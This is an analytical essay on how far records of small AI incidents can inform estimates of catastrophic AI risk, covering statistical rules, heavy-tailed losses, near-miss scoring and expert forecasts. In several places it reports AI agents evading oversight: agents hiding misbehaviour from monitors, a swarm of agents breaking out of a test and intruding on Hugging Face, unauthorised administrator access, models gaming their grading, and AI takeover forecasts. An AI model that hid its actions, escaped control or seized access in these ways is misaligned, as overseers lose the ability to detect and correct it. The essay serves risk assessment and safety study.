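If capable agents can hide misbehavior, a year with no detected incidents is hard to interpret. Suppose well-behaved agents never cause an incident, and people catch misbehaving ones in 80% of years. Someone who starts out 50% confident that the agents behave well should be 83% confident after a year with no detected incidents. If people catch misbehaving agents in only 10% of years, that confidence should rise only to 53%. Better monitoring therefore makes a year without detected incidents stronger evidence of good behavior, and it also makes incidents easier to stop.

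### Repairs after a harmless failure

A small failure can lead people to fix things before a large one, which is another possible reason to worry less, though Cowen doesn't list it. Dillon, Tinsley and Burns (2014), in *Near-Misses and Future Disaster Preparedness*, observe that organisations commonly learn from visible disasters and change their behaviour. They can learn the same lesson from a near miss, with much less harm, provided that people read it as a sign of vulnerability.

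Hugging Face tightened the rules on what can run on its servers and changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week. The attack had begun on a Saturday, so the second change was an obvious one. OpenAI could gain a great deal just by running the monitors it already had.

Repairs made after the incident can reduce the risk, even though they don't change what it revealed about the agents. If the intrusion led someone to double their estimate of the risk and the repairs then halved the risk, their estimate should return to its original value. Nobody has measured either effect. The repairs also help the companies that made them most, and an organisation that has never had an intruder may not have improved its alerts at all.

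Some repairs could make matters worse. Training an agent not to misbehave in ways that people have noticed may teach it to misbehave undetected, whereas limiting its access reduces what it can do whatever its aims are. In a comment that Alexander quotes, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, gives OpenAI credit for not using its models' written reasoning to train them out of bad behaviour, because the models might learn to hide their intentions instead.

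The political response has been faster than the earlier warnings suggested. On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve its data. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Members of Congress from both parties proposed a law that would require companies to be able to shut their systems down quickly. Alexander cautions that it may be too soon to credit the intrusion for the activity in Washington.

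Whether this attention will last is much less certain. The essay *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* stands by its author's earlier belief that politicians and the public would crack down on AI companies once the dangers became real. It says this incident might be the jolt that society needs, but also that society is "still mostly not waking up".

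## What many small incidents say about rare large ones

The incident collections show surprisingly little about a catastrophe, even though they hold thousands of failures, nearly all of them small. A defender of the argument from contained harm can reasonably reply that thousands of cases are better evidence than the Hugging Face intrusion, a single harmless loss of control, and they are much better evidence about the next small failure.

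### No catastrophe in thousands of incidents

In the early 1990s some surgeons reported long series of keyhole operations without a single death. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them of the statistical *rule of three*. If something has not happened in n independent cases, and n is more than about 30, the 95% upper limit on its chance per case is roughly 3/n. A surgeon with 300 operations and no deaths can rule out a death rate much above 1 in 100, but not a rate of 1 in 200.

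If each case has a chance p of disaster, the chance that all n cases go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

Suppose people have recorded 30,000 AI incidents and none was a catastrophe. The upper limit on the chance of catastrophe is then 1 in 10,000 per incident. At 30,000 incidents a year, there could still be an average of three catastrophes a year.

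The length of the record matters far more than the number of incidents in it. If a less strict editor had found 300,000 incidents in the same year, the limit per incident would drop to 1 in 100,000, but the yearly limit would still be three catastrophes. The large differences between published incident totals hardly matter here. To rule out a rate of more than one catastrophe per century, we would need 300 years without a catastrophe under unchanged conditions.

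The upper limit of three catastrophes a year is the highest rate at which a record with no catastrophes would still have a 5% chance of occurring. It isn't a forecast, and it ignores everything else we know, including that most recorded incidents, such as deepfakes, had no means of killing a million people. But those incidents also provide no evidence about whether an AI system could black out a country, so leaving them out may reduce the number of relevant trials to a few hundred or fewer.

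The rule also assumes that the cases are independent. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on AI insurance, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) note that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. A thousand incidents with one company's model come partly from the same software, so a flaw that appears only in rare conditions may not have shown up in any of them.

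Another approach is to estimate the chance of a catastrophe directly. Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed in the eighteenth century that if an event has happened S times in T trials, its chance in the next trial is (S + 1)/(T + 2). General-purpose AI has been in wide use for about four years, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, without a catastrophe. If each year counts as a trial, Laplace's rule gives a chance of (0 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 1 in 6, for the fifth year.

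The 1 in 6 figure isn't a forecast either. The rule starts by assuming that every possible yearly probability of catastrophe is equally likely, which implies a 1 in 2 chance in the first year, before any evidence. It would also give a 1 in 6 chance in the fifth year to any other event that hadn't happened in the first four, however implausible.

The answer can even depend on how we divide the same period into trials, as Sevilla and Erdil (2022) show in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. Treating the past four years as one trial gives a 33% chance of at least one catastrophe in the next four years, while treating them as four trials gives 44%. Their corrected formula, which does not depend on this choice, gives 50%. They warn that it performs poorly when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the observation period has been short, which many people think is the case with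 AI.

Laplace's rule also gives no weight to the possibility that the event never happens. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) describes an alternative from 1932 that does. If "never" starts with a probability of one half, then after four years without the event, the chance of it happening in the fifth is 1 in 36, compared with 1 in 6 under Laplace's rule. The record is the same, so the difference comes entirely from the starting assumption.

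### Heavy tails

These rules count events without asking about their size. If small and large losses follow one pattern, the small ones might reveal how likely the large ones are. The usual pattern for a heavy tail is the *Pareto distribution*, or power law. For losses above $1 million, the chance that a loss also exceeds some larger amount x is

($1 million ÷ x)^α

where α is the *tail exponent*. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail.

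| Share of losses above $1 million that exceed | Tail exponent 0.7 | Tail exponent 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 in 5 | 1 in 32 |
| $100 million | 1 in 25 | 1 in 1,000 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 126 | 1 in 32,000 |
| $100 billion | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 100 million |

If AI caused 1,000 losses above $1 million every year, we would expect a $100 billion catastrophe about every three years with an exponent of 0.7, and about every 32,000 years with an exponent of 1.5.

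Suppose an insurer has seen ten losses above $1 million, and all were below $10 million. That would happen about 11% of the time with an exponent of 0.7 and 72% of the time with 1.5, so the record favours the lighter tail by nearly seven to one. But an insurer who initially thought the two exponents equally likely should still put the chance that the next such loss exceeds $100 billion at about 1 in 24,000. That is more than a thousand times the chance if the exponent were known to be 1.5, and almost all of it comes from the remaining possibility that the exponent is 0.7.

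More data would help. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) gives the standard error of the exponent as roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of losses. With 50 losses, the estimate would be about 0.7 ± 0.1 or 1.5 ± 0.2, so the two exponents would be easy to tell apart. Small losses can therefore be useful in principle.

But hardly anyone has data on 50 AI losses with reliable dollar values. The main incident collections record the type of harm or rate it on a rough scale, and Hugging Face's disclosure gave no cost. Many trivial incidents can't make up for the missing data, because a power law usually holds only above some minimum size. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) found an exponent of 0.7 in 956 thefts and leaks of personal data, but only for those involving more than about 70,000 identities. Likewise, a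 thousand cases of a chatbot inventing a refund policy may be no help in estimating the exponent for large losses.

A curve that fits the recorded losses well may not hold for much larger ones. An insurer with data on losses between $1 million and $100 million would have to assume that the same curve continues to $100 billion, a thousand times the largest loss in the data. That assumption would be wrong if a lasting barrier put a ceiling on losses. If the ceiling were $1 billion, losses below $100 million would look almost the same as they would with no ceiling. Counting small losses therefore can't settle premise 2. Engineers would have to find the ceiling by studying what stops the damage.

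Very large losses could also be more likely than we would estimate from small ones. In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) analyses systems near a critical threshold, where small random changes can cause a sudden jump and produce heavy-tailed damage. This is a mathematical result about what could happen, and it doesn't show that any AI system in use is near such a threshold.

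Terrorism provides the most encouraging example of learning about large events from small ones. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. They removed the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest event. From the remaining attacks, they estimated an 11–35% chance of at least one attack of that size in those four decades, so the smaller attacks did show that one was plausible.

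Predicting the next decade was much harder. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013), a published comment, points out that the original paper's forecasts of a large terrorist attack in 2012–2021 ranged from 4% to 94%, depending on the tail model and the number of attacks. AI researchers have far fewer well-measured events than terrorism researchers do, so their forecasts would presumably be worse.

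Without AI data, an analyst can use a distribution from a similar field. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) starts from the failure record of conventional warehouse robots and adds a small probability of an extreme failure, drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. Experts choose that probability and how heavy the tail is. This is a sensible way to write down an assumption, but the experts' choices largely determine the resulting estimate of catastrophe.

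A heavy tail also makes long quiet periods normal. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, simulated histories in which the underlying risk of war never changed. Most contained a stretch at least as peaceful as the decades since the Second World War. The postwar pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years before it could be statistically distinguished from chance. The world may still have become safer, since 95 wars are too few to detect a modest improvement. But half a century without a very large war is weak evidence that the risk has fallen, so four years without an AI catastrophe is also weak evidence that the risk is low.

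Averages are just as misleading. According to *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), 92% of observations fall below the true average in some power laws of the 80/20 kind. The typical loss therefore looks reassuringly small, and the average of a short record is usually too low.

### Fewer failures per use, larger losses

The best evidence for optimism about incident rates comes from the insurance report by Trout and colleagues, which presents two indexes for 2023 to 2025. The incident index combines entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as counts of banned accounts and removed content. The usage index combines numbers of users and messages, the amount of text and other data that models processed, and business spending. Incidents grew by about 100% a year and use by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%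 over the two years.

The fall doesn't depend on any one source. Whichever source the authors left out, the ratio ended at between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. But the index is much less reliable. It has only three yearly points, and it mixes actual harm with misuse that companies blocked, without separating out near misses. They also suspect that under-reporting is growing, which would lower the ratio even if the models were no safer.

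Over the same period, the worst losses seem to have grown. The report's 2022 example is an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025 a Minnesota solar company was suing Google, saying that false statements in AI search results had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have since brought wrongful death suits that could each settle for millions.

These are selected examples, and an amount in a lawsuit is not a proven loss. Some growth in the largest loss would also be expected by chance, because more incidents give more chances for an extreme one. The incident index rose to 3.8 times its 2023 level. With an unchanged Pareto distribution, that increase alone would raise the typical largest loss by a factor of about 2.4 if the exponent were 1.5, or 6.7 if it were 0.7. The gap between one airline refund and tens of millions of dollars is far larger, so the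 report is probably right that the stakes have risen. It is unknown whether the tail has become heavier in the statistical sense, and the report's appendix acknowledges that its ratio does not describe the distribution of losses.

In nuclear power, accidents became less frequent, but the worst ones became more severe. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, studied 174 accidents between 1946 and 2014. The rate of costly accidents per reactor fell substantially after the 1970s, and the median damage fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But the tail of the damage distribution became much heavier, with an exponent of about 0.55. Fukushima in 2011 accounts for nearly 60% of all the damage in the record, so a total taken in 2010 would have missed more than half of it.

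Wheatley and colleagues suggest that better controls in complex systems often prevent small failures but lead to occasional extreme ones. They also think that plants reported more small accidents after 1979, which would lower the median accident size even if safety had not improved. Either way, a falling accident rate was a poor guide to total damage.

### When exposure changes

A past rate is useful only if the future resembles the period it came from. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, wrote that the harm done by AI at the time was limited by the power people put directly in its control. People have since given AI systems much more power.

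Suppose that failures per unit of use fall by 80%, use grows twentyfold, and wider access makes the average failure ten times as harmful. The first two figures are close to those in the insurance report, and the third is invented. Failures would become four times as common and total expected harm would rise fortyfold, even though each use would be much less likely to fail.

More use also raises the chance of a loss that hits many companies at once. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models several firms that rely on the same software service, which an AI agent at any one of them might disrupt. The chance of at least one shared loss is 1 − e^(−ξX), where X is the total amount of AI misbehaviour and ξ is the rate at which it causes such losses. If that chance is 1% this year, twenty times as much misbehaviour would raise it to about 18%. The formula keeps ξ fixed,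 so it understates the chance if firms also come to share more services.

The distribution of loss sizes can be more stable than the frequency of losses. Maillart and Sornette found that data thefts increased explosively until July 2006, while the proportion of large to small ones barely changed. Because the size distribution had an exponent of 0.7, more thefts also meant much larger record thefts. If AI incidents followed the same pattern, more of them would mean larger record losses as well as more small ones. The largest thefts also depended on how much there was to steal, and an organisation with ten times as many employees had a worst case about twenty times as large. The worst AI losses may likewise depend on how much a system can reach, although stolen identities are a very different kind of loss from blackouts or deaths.

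Trout and colleagues conclude that insurers can't rely on past AI losses alone, because the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months. By the time an insurer has collected two years of claims, most of those claims involve systems customers no longer use.

### Disasters nobody would survive

Nobody would survive human extinction to record it, so every historical record shows zero such events, however likely they were. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that estimates based on observed frequencies therefore systematically understate the risk of catastrophes that would leave no observers. If they are right, our survival so far is weak evidence that the risk of extinction from AI is low.

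Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disagrees. In one of his examples, a woman fishes with a net that has six-inch holes. She would catch no small fish however many were in the pond, so she learns little about them from catching none. Thomas accepts that reasoning for the net but not for our survival. We are more likely to survive if extinction events are rare, so our survival is evidence that they are rare. He argues that this evidence cancels out the supposed bias.

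Suppose someone thinks the yearly risk of extinction from AI is equally likely to be 50% or 1%. The chance of surviving four years is about 6% if the risk is 50% and 96% if it is 1%. On Thomas's view, surviving those four years should make the lower risk seem about fifteen times as likely as the higher one. On a strict version of the opposing view, survival should barely change the odds, because anyone around to check would find that humanity had survived.

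Thomas has the better argument here, at least for AI. The people asking the question were alive before the risk began, and nothing guaranteed that they would survive to December 2026. But four years of survival can rule out only very high risks. It barely distinguishes a yearly risk of 1% from one of 0.1%, since survival was at least 96% likely under both.

The dispute also doesn't apply to most catastrophes. If an AI system had killed a million people, more than eight billion others would still have been alive to notice, so observation selection can't explain why the record contains no such event.

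### Slips, trips and explosions

Factory safety managers long treated small accidents as a warning of serious ones. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. People drew this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many managers inferred that if they reduced the accidents at the bottom, the serious ones would fall in proportion. By the same reasoning, thousands of harmless AI incidents would also be a warning of serious ones.

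The safety engineer Fred Manuele criticized Heinrich's ratio, pointing out that nobody can check the original records and that serious injuries often have different causes from minor ones. The ratio was also about accidents of the same kind. A worker who trips on a hose three hundred times may eventually break a hip, but those trips will not cause a refinery explosion.

The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery showed that managers can miss a serious danger by tracking the wrong accidents. The plant had a low rate of personal injuries. On 23 March, workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower, an alarm failed to sound, and flammable liquid escaped from a vent stack and ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded that the low injury rate had given BP a false picture of the danger.

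Managers could have learned much more about the risk of an explosion from other small incidents than from slips and trips, because those other incidents involved some of the steps that lead to an explosion. The Board found that the same stack had released flammable material in eight earlier serious incidents, and that the liquid in the tower had risen too high during most previous start-ups. BP had not investigated these events.

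AI incidents differ in the same way. A chatbot inventing a refund policy is closer to a worker tripping on a hose, while an agent gaining administrator access without permission is closer to a release from the stack. Counting each as one incident hides this difference.

A good record can also make an organisation less safe, as it did when NASA's managers stopped worrying about the shuttle's foam. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a similar problem in self-adjusting controllers from the 1970s and 1980s that would run smoothly for a long time and then suddenly start to oscillate. The calm period was part of the cause, because the controller received too little varied input to keep its model of the plant accurate, and its settings drifted.

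### Scoring near misses

Nuclear regulators use small incidents to estimate the risk of large ones, without assuming that the two are alike. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme that looks for *precursors*, events that went part of the way towards damaging a reactor's core. Its analysts take the failures that happened and estimate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. An event counts as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

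In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining was holding back the pressure. Nobody was hurt, so a database of harms would have recorded almost nothing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000, which made the incident one of the most serious accident precursors in decades.

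This method suits AI incidents better than the alternatives. Heinrich's triangle assumes a fixed ratio that nobody has measured for AI, and fitting a tail exponent takes dozens of valued losses. Precursor scoring can extract information from one harmless event, provided analysts know which barriers remained. For an agent that has broken out of a test, they would need answers to questions such as these:

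| What would have had to happen next | Where an estimate could come from |
|---|---|
| The agent reaches an organisation with dangerous equipment | Records of how agents choose targets |
| It gets from the office network to the controllers | Attack tests in isolated industrial laboratories |
| It sends a harmful command | Reruns of the incident with simulated equipment |
| Independent safety devices fail | Maintenance records and engineering tests |
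| The damage spreads beyond one site | Surveys of shared software and equipment |

The hardest part is combining the barriers' chances of failing. If four barriers remained and each had an independent 1 in 10 chance of failing, the chance of all four failing would be 1 in 10,000. But an agent skilled enough to get past one barrier is more likely to get past the next. If the first barrier still had a 1 in 10 chance of failing, but each later barrier failed half the time once the previous one had failed, the chance would be 1 in 80.

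Nuclear analysts have underestimated this kind of dependence. Wheatley and colleagues report that almost all statistical studies have found that the industry's scenario-based methods greatly understate the risk of accidents, partly because analysts leave out scenarios or misjudge how one failure leads to another. Precursor scoring relies on the same kind of model. It also works best on equipment that changes slowly, whereas an AI agent may be obsolete within months. Analysts would therefore have to recalculate an AI score whenever a more capable model came into use. For now, the method is probably most useful for ranking incidents by how close they came to disaster, and the exact probabilities are much less reliable.

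Robotaxis and AI-controlled industrial equipment would be good places to start, because engineers already know most of the barriers. General-purpose agents would be much harder, since nobody can list everything they might reach.

Today's incident collections lack the data needed for this. Each entry would have to record what access the system had, how far it got, and what stopped it, whether a safeguard, the agent's own aim or luck. The collections would also need many more near misses, including cases where a built-in safeguard worked, which the AI Incident Database usually leaves out.

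Analysts would also need exposure figures to turn scores for single events into a rate. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, separates everything a business has at risk from the part that AI influences, the decisions a failure affected, and the decisions that led to harm. It also compares the losses with what would have happened without the AI. Where nobody has a defensible loss distribution, it recommends reporting stress scenarios instead of a figure for extreme losses.

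Companies have little reason to publish such data on their own, because near misses are embarrassing and competitors could learn from them. Trout and colleagues propose a shared database of incidents and near misses that would include insurers' private records, and an anonymous reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation. There is a precedent in anaesthesia, where American insurers and anaesthetists pooled confidential malpractice claims and used them to develop safer practices. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. That project had the advantage of studying deaths that had already happened, whereas an AI version would have to persuade companies to report failures that hurt nobody.

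## How risk estimates take the gap into account

Any estimate of catastrophic risk from AI includes a guess about how often a digital failure would turn into a physical disaster. Most published estimates hide that guess inside a single percentage. It is easier to see if we write the estimate as a product of three numbers:

catastrophes per year = serious losses of control per year × chance that one gains enough reach to cause a catastrophe × chance that nobody stops it in time

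Suppose there are ten serious losses of control a year, roughly the number disclosed for 2026 on a generous count. Suppose also that people fail to stop one in ten of those that gain enough reach. Both figures are illustrative, as are the three values for reach in the table.

| Chance of gaining enough reach | Catastrophes per year | Chance of at least one in five years | Chance that none of ten losses of control gains that reach |
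|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.05% | 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.5% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 22% | 60% |

Premise 2 of the argument from contained harm amounts to a claim that the chance in the first column will stay low however capable AI becomes. We can't tell from one year's record whether it is low even now, because a year in which no agent gains that much reach is fairly likely even if the chance is 0.05.

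Someone who considers all three values equally likely should expect about 0.017 catastrophes a year, the average of the three results. This average is 17 times the middle result, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the chance is 0.05. So someone can think a low value is twice as likely as a high one and still have a fairly alarming estimate.

The formula treats the three numbers as independent, but agents that can gain control of dangerous equipment would probably be harder to stop than others. If people failed to stop half of them instead of a tenth, every result would be five times as high.

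The formula also leaves out many ways AI could contribute to a catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) examines six: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. The formula covers at most the two kinds of loss of control, and it fits the gradual kind badly because there is no single event to count. It leaves out a terrorist's use of an obedient chatbot, because the terrorist hasn't lost control of it. It also leaves out a purely financial catastrophe, which wouldn't require physical reach.

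### The Delphi study

In a widely reported Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revised their answers. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it reached a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody took extra precautions.

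The highest estimates were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities (95% confidence interval 16.9 to 26.4) and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. Both fell to 12% in a scenario where governments and organisations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

A 21.5% chance over five years is about what the formula gives with a reach of 0.05, but the two figures measure different things. An expert could have been thinking of a collapse of democracy, or of $100 billion in fraud that injured nobody. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the experts put the odds of dangerous weapons abilities or mass harm "that could kill millions" at one in five. That description leaves out both possibilities. The article also connected the findings with the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened eight months after the last round.

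The financial threshold may also be easier to reach than it sounds. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, but raised it after pilot testing because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Five years of losses at that rate, whether or not they involved AI, would total about $100 billion. An expert who added up losses this way could have reached the threshold without imagining any disaster.

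Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 risks, because they did not ask about the combined risk and the outcomes are probably correlated. If each risk had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be about 85%.

The sample is another reason for caution. The researchers could track responses for 826 of the experts they invited, of whom 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others signed up through a public form. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Each expert also assessed only risks in their own field, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than proven forecasters do. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* mentions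 that the panel included two staff of Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which funded the study, but two people out of 272 can't have had much effect on the averages.

A commenter on *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, the researchers' post about the study, makes a more interesting criticism by asking whether the probabilities would change much if the question covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they wouldn't, AI may not have increased the risks at all, and experts may associate the risks with AI only because AI is becoming part of everything.

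The incident record influenced the study's severity scale more than its estimates. Saeri and colleagues adapted their severity levels partly from the CSET framework for classifying AI harms, but the probabilities are the experts' own judgements rather than figures derived from incident counts. The experts disagreed more about risks such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities, which have no historical rates to start from.

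### Forecasting panels and markets

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, people who predicted world events unusually well in earlier tournaments. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked them how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happened, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031.

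Fifty deaths is a low threshold for a forecast that runs to 2050. If the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX counted as AI, such an event would already have happened twice. The forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. In the second case, the operator would have given the AI access to the infrastructure on purpose, so the AI wouldn't need to gain it.

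The panel also estimated the chance of a far larger disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the experts' answers with those of four leading AI models, which answered a similar question on 10 September.

| Who made the forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
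|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, assuming slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, with no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, assuming rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models (median) | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts can't have reached these figures by extrapolating from smaller disasters. A tenth of humanity is about 16 million times 50 people. Even with a tail as heavy as the one for data thefts, a 62% chance of the smaller event would imply only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of the larger one by 2050. The experts' 2% is roughly 2,000 times higher. They were presumably thinking of a separate route to mass death, such as an AI takeover or an engineered pathogen, for which ordinary accidents would provide little evidence.

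The experts' answers also bear on the question about the Delphi study. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2050 at 4.2%, about twice their figure for AI, so they distinguish AI risk from risk in general. But some of those who attributed a large share of the risk to AI argued, much as the commenter suspected, that AI is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine.

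Some of the forecasters doubted that deaths would reach a tenth of humanity because they expected warning events to lead to protective laws first. Their low estimates assume that people will act on warnings, so the estimates don't justify ignoring them.

The AI models had much more opportunity to use the incident record. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that each model searches the web, reads sources and gives a short rationale, and repeats its forecasts every week. The models answered after the summer's intrusions and the experts before, and the models were more pessimistic about 2050. This doesn't show that the intrusions caused the difference, because the forecasters were different too. The models' estimates ranged from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

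It isn't clear how much weight to give these forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that we still need to learn how far this success carries over to other kinds of question. Good Judgment, a rival forecasting company, objects in *Not So Fast* that the Institute compares constantly improving models with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. Questions about an unprecedented catastrophe are also very different from those on which either humans or models have proved themselves.

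Human forecasters have a mixed record on AI. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions settled by mid-2025, which gives little reason to prefer either figure. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters underestimated the speed of AI development over the past 18 months more than AI researchers or company leaders did. Forecasters who expect AI to advance too slowly will give too little weight to the rapid scenario, in which the experts' risk estimate for 2050 is five times their estimate in the slow scenario. They could still be right, however, that AI is unlikely to kill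 a tenth of humanity.

Prediction markets mostly concern smaller disasters. *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* shows a Manifold market as it stood in mid-2025. The market counted each death as $10 million of damage, so 100 deaths would meet the threshold. Traders put the chance at 34% by the end of 2026 and 71% by the end of 2030. The probability rose by only two points between the 2028 and 2029 deadlines and then by 16 points for 2030, which looks more like thin trading than a considered view. *Probability of AI caused disaster* describes a similar Manifold series in which most markets had fewer than 15 traders. That series doesn't count disasters caused by an AI system following an authorised person's orders, so it excludes most military use.

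Traders on these markets bet on what the incident record will contain, so they have a reason to study it. A few questions are about the intrusions themselves. On Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027*, 14 forecasters gave a 7% chance that investigators would confirm the Hugging Face swarm took any of OpenAI's model weights.

### Reference classes

Another way to start an estimate is to find a group of similar events and ask how often they ended in disaster. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) applies this method to human extinction caused by AI systems more capable than people. Its estimates of the chance by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the choice of events and how they are combined.

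The estimates vary widely depending on the comparison. Comparison with known threats to humanity, such as asteroids, gave a risk of at most 0.056% over fifty years. Comparison with previous inventions that people had found threatening gave between about 0.6% and 6%. None of those inventions wiped us out, so those numbers come largely from the statistical starting assumption. The most alarming comparison was with species that died out after a more capable species arrived. One measure, based on large animals after humans reached their habitat, gave 67%.

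Freitas-Groff was unusual in using the AI incident record directly in his calculation. He multiplied the frequency of "critical" AI incidents by the chance that such an incident would kill eight billion people, using several assumed distributions of deaths. The highest result was 0.104%. He called the fit tenuous and poor. One of the averages he reports is higher than that maximum, so there is probably an error in the figures. Even if the error were corrected, the result would depend mostly on the assumed distributions, because no AI incident has come anywhere near eight billion deaths.

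He also estimated that such systems might come to control between 5% and 60% of humanity's current resources. An estimate limited to deaths leaves out this kind of loss, which is a large part of what people fear about losing control.

### Insiders' warnings

People who work on AI often quote a personal *p(doom)*, their estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives typical figures of 10% or 20%, and sometimes far more. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. These estimates are far higher than the panels', even though killing everyone is a much stricter threshold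 than killing a tenth of humanity.

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI models from human feedback, has avoided giving a number in his recent warnings. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported in September that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. In November, according to Forbes Australia, he told an audience in Toronto that there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". His concern is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. The Hugging Face agents behaved very much like that, so the record supports his concern about gaming, but it doesn't show how likely such behaviour is to end in a takeover.

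The columnist Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, doubts that exchanging such numbers is useful. He quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Forecasters normally learn by setting a deadline and checking the result, but nobody would be left to check a correct prediction of human extinction. Harford is more positive about forecasting smaller losses, because people can observe them and might learn something from them about larger ones. This reasoning applies much better to cybercrime, for which the FBI has years of dollar figures, than to losses of control, for which there are no such figures.

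### Who changed their minds after the intrusions

It is hard to find anyone who estimated the risk both before and after the intrusions of 2026. The Delphi ratings date from late 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's human panel answered about a month before agents attacked Hugging Face. The institute's AI forecasts began in September, so there is no earlier figure to compare them with. The best test of whether the intrusions changed people's estimates would be to ask the same panel the same questions again.

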